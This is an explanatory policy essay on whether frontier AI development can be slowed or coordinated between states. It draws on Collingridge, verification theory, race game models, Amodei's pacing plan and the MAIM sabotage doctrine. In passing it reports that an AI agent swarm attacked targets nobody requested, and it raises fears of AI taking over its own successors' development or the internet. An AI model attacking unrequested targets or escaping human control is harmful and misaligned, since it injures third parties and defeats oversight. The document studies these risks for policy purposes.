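# Slowing or coordinating AI when electronics and national defence depend on it

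## What slowing AI would mean, and how AI is tied to electronics and defence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as writing programs, reading satellite photographs or steering a vehicle. People have argued since at least 2023 about whether companies or governments should slow its development. A common objection is that it is too late to slow AI, because it runs on computer chips, chips are in everything, and the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia already use AI.

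That may be right, but it follows directly only if "AI" is a single thing that a country either has or gives up. In practice, the word covers at least four layers, and a limit on one need not affect the others.

### Four layers

The bottom layer is ordinary chips, such as the processors, memory and controllers in phones, cars, washing machines, power stations and missiles. Most of them do no AI work, and those that do usually run small models trained elsewhere. A cruise missile from the 1990s, for example, contains many chips but no advanced AI.

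AI accelerators sit above these. They are specialised chips that do the arithmetic of large models far faster than an ordinary processor can. Their owners keep them in data centres, often linking many thousands into a cluster. Compute means both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. Developers use compute for training, which produces a model or makes it more capable, and for inference, which is running the finished model to get work out of it. Many accelerators can do either, so hardware used to answer customers' questions one day could be used to train a new model the next.

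A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of making more capable ones. Some developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter.

Applications, at the top, use models to do particular jobs. Examples include a chatbot, a bank's fraud filter, a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, and a munition that steers itself to a target.

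Entanglement means that the same AI, chips or data centres serve civilian, commercial and military purposes, so limiting one use limits the others. The degree of entanglement need not be the same at every layer.

### Where a brake could act

A government that wanted to slow AI could start by restricting the sale of AI accelerator chips or the machines that make them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, supports such restrictions on China, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government could also limit the size of computing clusters or require their owners to register them. It could cap the compute used in any one training run, or forbid training beyond some threshold of capability. It could try to restrict research itself, but research is much harder to monitor because a good idea may need only a few people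 and a modest experiment.

The remaining points of intervention come after a model exists. A developer can hold back its release. A regulator can block deployment (the use of a finished model in products, infrastructure or military systems) in some sectors and allow it in others. States can prohibit one use, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and leave other uses unrestricted.

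Even the companies that say they want to go slower have not settled what they mean by that. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists three candidates for an industry standard: model capabilities, how compute is allocated, and how a company divides its resources between deploying current models and developing new ones.

The choice makes a large difference to what slows down. When Elon Musk endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would keep it away from criminals, but the developer could still use it in-house to build a stronger successor, the process that most alarms many people who want a slowdown. A cap on training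 runs would do roughly the opposite, delaying the next model while leaving every existing model on sale.

This is also why slowing development differs so much from withdrawing systems that people already rely on. If the next frontier model arrives two years late, a hospital, a railway and an air-defence unit can keep using the software they have. Withdrawal would force each of them to find a replacement or return to older routines. Withdrawing an open-weight model may be impossible, because nobody can recall the copies.

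Pacing means continuing frontier AI development at a deliberately slower rate, usually slowing by no more than the lead over a rival allows. A pause is an agreed stop to advances in frontier capability. Both would allow existing systems, including military ones, to stay in use.

The separation is not quite complete, which gives the objection some weight. A limit on the total number of accelerators, rather than on training runs, would also restrict inference, and this would constrain existing services as their users multiplied. Military planners who have counted on next year's model will also see a delay as a loss, whatever systems they are allowed to keep.

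### The Collingridge dilemma

Long before the current argument about AI, the British scholar David Collingridge described how people notice the need to control a technology only once control is out of reach. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that people could easily change a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, changing the design or use of cars would have been simple, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found the car very hard to change.

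On this account, technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling point to further obstacles in his work that later writers tend to skip. Competition between states, as well as between firms, narrows the options until everyone is trying to go faster down the same path instead of looking for another. Scale makes mistakes expensive to correct. Collingridge's marks of scale were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which apply to a modern AI data centre.

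AI may also present both halves of the dilemma at once, becoming embedded while its consequences are still poorly understood. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) points to continuous deployment in critical infrastructure, where operators may recognise the bad consequences only after serious harm.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, stress that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself and spent much effort on ways to keep a technology controllable. His main remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes will show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a planner as ignorant of the future as Collingridge supposes cannot tell how much of it is worth buying. Croy answers that planners are rarely so ignorant. Knowledge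 arrives gradually, and most technologies spend a long time between the stage when it is too early to know and the stage when it is too late to act.

The dilemma has been less severe in practice than its strict form implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. Regulators limited car exhaust emissions, for example, when millions of polluting cars were already on the road. According to the article, civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records partly because their risks are concentrated in a limited number of facilities or standardised designs and are managed by technically competent organisations. Control has also been more successful for risks from research than for those from technology already in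 use, and less successful for capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

Some layers of AI fit the favourable description and others fit the unfavourable one. Frontier training happens at a fairly small number of very large sites run by a handful of companies, while finished models and their applications are extremely diffuse. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", and this vagueness is a serious problem for AI because it includes technologies at both stages. By any standard, ordinary chips are late and an untrained model is early, even if the model will run in existing buildings. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against withdrawing deployed AI but a much weaker one against delaying the next generation.

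### Distinguishability and integration

Collingridge asked how a society controls its own technology. When rival states agree to limit a technology, each must also be able to tell whether the other is complying. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of twenty-four technologies with which states have armed themselves. They observe that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so we can infer little from AI having both about whether states can limit it. Vaynman and Volpe focus on two properties that vary between technologies.

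Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ physically (a battleship has guns and armour that a freighter lacks), whether they come out of the same development process, whether armed forces deploy theirs in visibly different ways, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, other states can see the activity without recognising it as cheating, so the parties to an agreement need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect violations.

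Integration is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies with many uses and a low cost per additional unit spread furthest. The more integrated a technology is, the more sensitive information an inspection can expose. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to confirm that it builds no armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many the country could build in a war, and how the firm makes its batteries. Inspectors at a site devoted to a niche technology learn little beyond what the agreement covers.

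When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, verifying an agreement requires close inspection. If the technology is also widely integrated, close inspection is dangerous for the state that allows it, so there may be no level of access that is enough for one side and tolerable to the other. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and they find that states almost never reached agreements on technologies in it. States have often coped with one of the two problems alone. For example, civilian nuclear plants look much like part of a weapons programme, but the technology is niche, and governments have let inspectors in.

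Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in code that states would refuse to show. They recognize that politics and the balance of power also affect the outcome, but their comparison holds those equal. Their forecast treats AI as one technology, though the outlook varies across its layers.

| Layer | Can an observer tell military from civilian? | How integrated is it? |
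|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | Hardly ever; the same part can go into a car or a missile | Almost completely, in armies and economies alike |
| AI accelerators | Not from the chip, which can serve either purpose | Widely through the services they run, though the hardware sits mostly in data centres |
| Trained models | Rarely; one file can serve both, and conversion may take only new instructions | Widely, and a further copy costs almost nothing |
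| Applications | Sometimes; a missile interceptor is plain to see, the software in a small drone is not | Anything from one specialised unit to every office |

Ordinary chips and trained models belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe excluded microprocessors and other components that are not themselves weapons from their study, but noted that most of these would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated. No international agreement has limited those technologies, though they add that states had little to gain from trying. Whether a slowdown of frontier AI would have to cover ordinary chips depends on how cleanly accelerators can be separated from them.

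The row for accelerators is the most open to dispute. The Vaynman and Volpe scale measures the difference between military and civilian use. A ban on military training runs would require inspectors to determine a computation's purpose, which puts it squarely in the dead zone. A cap on all very large training runs, regardless of who conducts them or why, would require inspectors to determine only a computation's size, which is easier. They may still need access to buildings full of military and commercial secrets, so the problem of integration remains.

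### Why the question became urgent in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. He thinks that similar calls in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach safety researchers much, but he gave two reasons for slowing now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole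 internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. But President Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer recount.

People take four main positions on slowing AI. Some think it is no longer possible, because rivalry and AI's entanglement with electronics and defence have gone too far. Others, including Amodei, want companies and allied governments to start pacing frontier development without waiting for a treaty. A third group thinks only a treaty will work, and that it must include a pause and verification, which means checking that each party is keeping to the agreed limits. The fourth would restrict particular military uses and leave development alone. These groups differ in values, but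 much of their disagreement is about facts: how far American, Chinese and Russian forces really depend on advanced AI, whether AI can be separated from ordinary electronics and infrastructure, whether inspectors could catch a violation in time without exposing military secrets, how earlier attempts to restrain embedded technologies turned out, and what Washington, Beijing and Moscow are willing to sign.

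## The case that AI can no longer be slowed

People who say it is too late to slow AI may mean that no government can, or that one could but would be foolish to try while its rivals carry on. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, made both claims in *AI Is Already at War* (2023), an essay she also submitted to the US Senate's forum on AI. She wrote that stopping American progress was impossible because the mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the skills, and both creativity and profit drive the work. She also thought that trying would be a mistake, because China was working hard to overtake the United States in military AI.

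### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Flournoy's first claim is right about AI as a whole. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, makes a similar point about weapons in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). The ingredients of AI weapons, such as drone designs, explosives, processors and open-weight models, are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. He doubts the major powers could ever fully control them, even if they agreed to try.

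Somebody may still be able to slow the frontier, because training a leading model takes a great many accelerators and the electricity to run them, as well as know-how. Some of the best evidence that these inputs matter comes from opponents of any AI treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, that the key inputs are concentrated in Western and allied hands. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they want Washington to use them to slow AI in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

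The US government acts on the same belief. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Such controls don't block all access. Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. But the controls can still delay a rival, which is enough to slow AI.

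Washington can also slow AI at home. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law because no AI-specific safety law existed, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The ban restricted finished models but not training, which developers can hold back themselves. Altman said in September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

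So governments and companies can slow frontier AI, at least for some years. The harder arguments concern what happens to those that do.

### Military advantage

Ferguson gives four reasons why armed forces will keep moving towards AI. No human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. AI already beats people at navigating terrain, identifying targets and evading defences. Only AI-enabled defences could react fast enough to an attack by ten thousand drones. And cheap chips make it possible to put AI inside every drone, which then depends less on communications that an enemy can jam. An army that gave all this up would expect to lose to one that had not. (Ferguson discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups.)

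This is a good argument against disarming, but a weaker one against slowing frontier AI development. Nuclear weapons aside, Ferguson expects military power to depend on drone manufacturing, AI capabilities and infrastructure, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. Of these, frontier development mainly affects AI capabilities. His main example of success is Ukraine, which has no frontier AI developer of its own but makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and revises its products within weeks in response to feedback from front-line units.

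Ferguson also expects the great powers to run enormous drone forces with military models in massive data centres. If he is right, a country that lagged behind the AI frontier for a long time would eventually be weaker on the battlefield. It is uncertain how soon that would happen, and an argument for racing depends on it happening soon.

### Cheating

Dodge and Hochberg's main objection to an agreement is that China would cheat. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because American law would make American firms comply, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from a limit that bound only its competitors. The side that cheats keeps learning about the restricted technology after the other side has stopped. Dodge and Hochberg see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Treaty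 of Versailles and in Soviet arms control.

They think inspections would not help, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. According to a closing note, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this point. They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible".

Versailles is an awkward precedent for the claim about inspection because, by Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty and lacked the will to act. The phishing example is about the use of a finished model, and enforcing a cap on the size of training runs would not require inspecting how models are used. The chokepoints would also limit the gains from cheating. If Chinese developers are short of advanced chips when they race openly, they will still be short of them if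 they race in secret.

The legal difference between the United States and China is harder to answer. An American company that broke a federal limit would risk being exposed by whistleblowers or reporters and taken to court, and the US government can't count on the same pressures in China. An agreement that relied on good faith alone would therefore be a bad deal for the United States.

### Existing reliance, and the Trump administration's reasons

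Flournoy listed military uses of AI that already existed in 2023. American forces were beginning to use it to predict when ships and aircraft would need maintenance, and intelligence officers used it daily to search thousands of images. But she complained that the government struggled to adopt AI quickly and was still building the computing infrastructure for large models. Delaying the next frontier model would not remove the tools already in use.

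The economic argument is more immediate, since a slowdown would cost money at once. President Trump put the point as "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" The AI buildout has accounted for a large share of American growth in his second term, according to the Associated Press in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Shares slipped on the first Monday after Amodei's call for pacing, as investors considered whether demand for chips and building materials would weaken.

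Trump's other reasons that month were mostly about China. On 13 September he said he wanted to keep the American lead in AI "because whoever wins AI wins", and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but said losing that lead would threaten national security. The next day Vice President JD Vance warned of an arms race with China and said the companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

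At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Four days later he explained why he would not cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). On 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews, but the same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

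Most of this debate is about whether the United States should slow down AI. When Trump accuses his critics of wanting to stop American progress, he assumes they could stop it.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, was blunter. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, and suggested that the companies also feared being sued over a damaging cyberattack. If they thought their unreleased models were frightening, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as Garekar reports. Sacks may be right about the motives, and he is right that a company can slow itself. But a company that slows alone may lose customers to a competitor, which is why Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown. States face a similar risk if they slow down alone.

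### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument for racing depends on their order.

Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster, such as people losing control of an AI system, and that each state would lose 10 points in a disaster, whoever caused it. Each state's expected loss is then 15 per cent of 10, or 1.5 points. The table shows A's points, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

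| A's choice | No danger, B holds back | No danger, B races | With danger, B holds back | With danger, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

Without the danger, A does better by racing, whatever B does, which makes racing A's dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and with these payoffs neither side has a reason to keep a promise to hold back unless something punishes whoever breaks it.

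Once the danger is counted, A still prefers to race if B races. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 3 points for holding back and 2.5 for racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable. This game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

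The switch happens when the expected loss from the disaster exceeds 1 point, which is what a state gains by racing alone instead of sharing in restraint. Even then, A needs some trust in B. With an expected loss of 1.5 points, holding back earns A half a point more than racing if B also holds back, and 1 point less if B races, so A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the expected loss were 5 points, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. Restraint requires less trust when the danger is greater, and inspections can provide some of the trust still needed.

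These payoffs assume that a second racer adds no danger. If A's joining the race raised the expected loss by more than a point, for example because both sides then skimped on safety, A should hold back even if its rival raced.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation yields the most economic growth, but in the stable outcome each side sabotages the other. A single round leaves no time for a state to discover cheating and resume its own work, whereas a real race would last for years.

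In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a fuller model of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. They assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of experts. They vary the gap between the leading state and the follower, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

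When both states see little downside to racing, they race, especially if they are closely matched. A larger perceived downside produces the stag hunt, and a very large one leads both to pause. In some cases the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate doubt that anyone can win.

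The choice between racing and slowing down in these games depends on how much danger leaders perceive. Trump calls the danger a hoax, and if he believes that, the payoffs do favour racing. A president who believed Amodei's warnings could accept the same logic and want a mutual slowdown. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but they think perceptions are shifting. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though this is weak evidence about what Trump or Xi believes.

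### A race that both sides lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race believe, then racing is extremely dangerous. An advantage that large would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a rival that understood this would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's forces would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state lost control. If the state kept control, whoever directed the system would have more power than democratic checks could contain.

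Their reply is weaker against Flournoy, whose military argument depends only on an ordinary advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that if a race produces no decisive advantage, both sides could end up with more destructive forces in a stand-off like the nuclear one. Both could then be worse off than before the race, even if one had gained on the other. Trump describes a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", which leaves out this outcome.

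Mateusz also warns that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. Evidence from early 2025 suggested that China's leaders were mostly interested in particular applications of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. However, Roussel and colleagues recount that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than a state programme, but American officials would find it hard to ignore.

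In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to race is greatest near parity, and a state with a large lead has more room to pause because it would still probably win. Trump's favourite reason for not slowing, that the United States is well ahead, fits poorly with this. The leader's main worry is a follower that keeps going, so how long the leader can safely slow depends on the size of its lead and how quickly the follower closes it.

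## The case for slowing without a treaty

Without a treaty, a state that is ahead in AI can still slow its own companies and use up some of its lead, as Dario Amodei argues it should. It can also threaten to sabotage any rival that rushes to build superintelligence, and expect the same threat in return. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this second approach in 2025.

### What Amodei would slow

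Under the pacing Amodei describes in his September essay, companies would spend longer on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on safeguards against misuse, and outsiders would confirm that they had done the work. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*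 describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei's plan doesn't require the first two steps to wait for the third.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and pacing. The law would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies could keep using the old model during the wait, so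 the delay would slow them only to the extent that the new model is better at research.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe.

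### Why the lead sets the limit

Amodei argues that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The table shows how many months China would take to catch up, assuming both countries have been advancing at the same speed and China continues at that speed.

| American lead at the start | US at three-quarters speed | US at half speed | US stops |
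|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 months | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 13 months | 52 | 26 | 13 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. With a seven-month lead, the United States can delay its own progress by at most seven months before China catches up. So on these assumptions, the lead alone can't provide Amodei's year or two of delay unless it is larger than most people think. Otherwise, either the United States has to widen its lead, which is why Amodei supports chip export controls, or China has to slow down too.

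Most recent estimates of America's lead over China fall between three and nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average at about seven. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks's figure of six to nine. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* said in spring 2026 that a lead of more than a year had shrunk to two or three months.

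Part of the disagreement is about models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, points out that China also has unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

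### Would China keep up its speed?

The table assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk argues that it does, and compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), wait for training data to get cheaper, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers lose some of these advantages.

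The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers close about half of that lead, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

These figures also suggest that pacing would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so the lead depends on the number of doublings. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling, or about a quarter of the 13-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under limits on compute, but probably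 not all of it.

If American companies held finished models back from the public, their real lead over Chinese developers might not shrink, because those developers would have less to copy. But this wouldn't slow progress inside the American companies, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, so it would do little to address Amodei's worry that AI is building its own successors.

Washington can't count the full benefit of both these arguments. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China would fall further behind and the United States would have more room to slow. But China would also rely less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

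### Is the lead large enough?

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026), on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Hal Brands is more conditional in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute. He thinks that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it also needs to get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return. On this view, the American lead provides time, and possibly bargaining power, but cannot permanently replace Chinese cooperation.

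In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines the advantages that supposedly let China catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks advanced chips to run on it. Nor are many Chinese-origin AI researchers returning home. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian worries more that people in Washington want a bigger lead before they slow down, yet nobody Qian asked could say how big. If they always want a bigger lead, they will never slow down. The most obvious way to get one is to speed up American AI development, including by having AI improve itself, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

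The military value of a lead of a few months is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls such a lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. If so, losing a few months at the frontier would make little difference on the battlefield in the near term. The remaining worry is a model so capable that it changes military power in less time than armed forces usually take to absorb new AI.

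### What one company's delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial", given how small the gap is between the leading companies.

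The delay to the frontier as a whole is probably much shorter. Anthropic is one of several companies near the frontier, and its competitors have not stopped. It can also keep using its existing models to help with smaller experiments. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. Most of that work continues when one stage of one model's training is delayed. The six weeks may still do some good, since better protection against theft is useful even if the frontier barely slows.

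Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the training delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. But its October filing to sell shares had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

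OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). So companies will pause briefly on their own, but a slowdown of many months would require them to trust that competitors were slowing too.

### Companies, antitrust law and the White House

Companies that slowed together would need the tools their employees called for in September. Leicht and Singer explain that these tools would let a company show it is keeping its word, but that the science is young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

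Embedded evaluators are the most readily available tool, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has begun working with some. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports will constrain a company determined to game them.

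Evaluators can't punish anyone, either. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei, despite his alarm, did not delay Anthropic's share sale.

A company that refuses to take part is a serious problem even if all the others are sincere. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's plan. But Leicht warns that if one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. Its competitors would also have a commercial reason to follow it.

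AI companies might not be allowed to agree to slow down. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making private deals that weaken competition, and a joint limit on how fast they improve their products could look like one. Amodei has therefore asked for a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes much the same charge of regulatory capture as Sacks, arguing that newer companies could not afford to comply with heavy regulation. This is a good reason to limit only the very largest training runs, but it doesn't show whether slowing those runs would be safe or wise.

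Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective method because it would cover companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. With a law, competitors also wouldn't need to make a private deal. But both a waiver and a law depend on the federal government, and President Trump has refused to slow down. Until the government changes its position, pacing within the lead is limited to what each company is willing to do by itself.

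### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume less cooperation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a great power to try to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system.

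They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in three stages:

1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, using spies, hacking and satellites.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the others threaten to disable it. They could begin by covertly disrupting its training runs, move on to cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and in the last resort bomb it.
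3. Since each state expects its own bid to fail, none makes one.

The most important danger sign in the paper is AI research that runs without human researchers, because it could quickly put one state far ahead. Ordinary AI development would continue below that threshold, so MAIM is more a limit on how far AI development can go than a way to slow it. The paper pairs MAIM with efforts to stay competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

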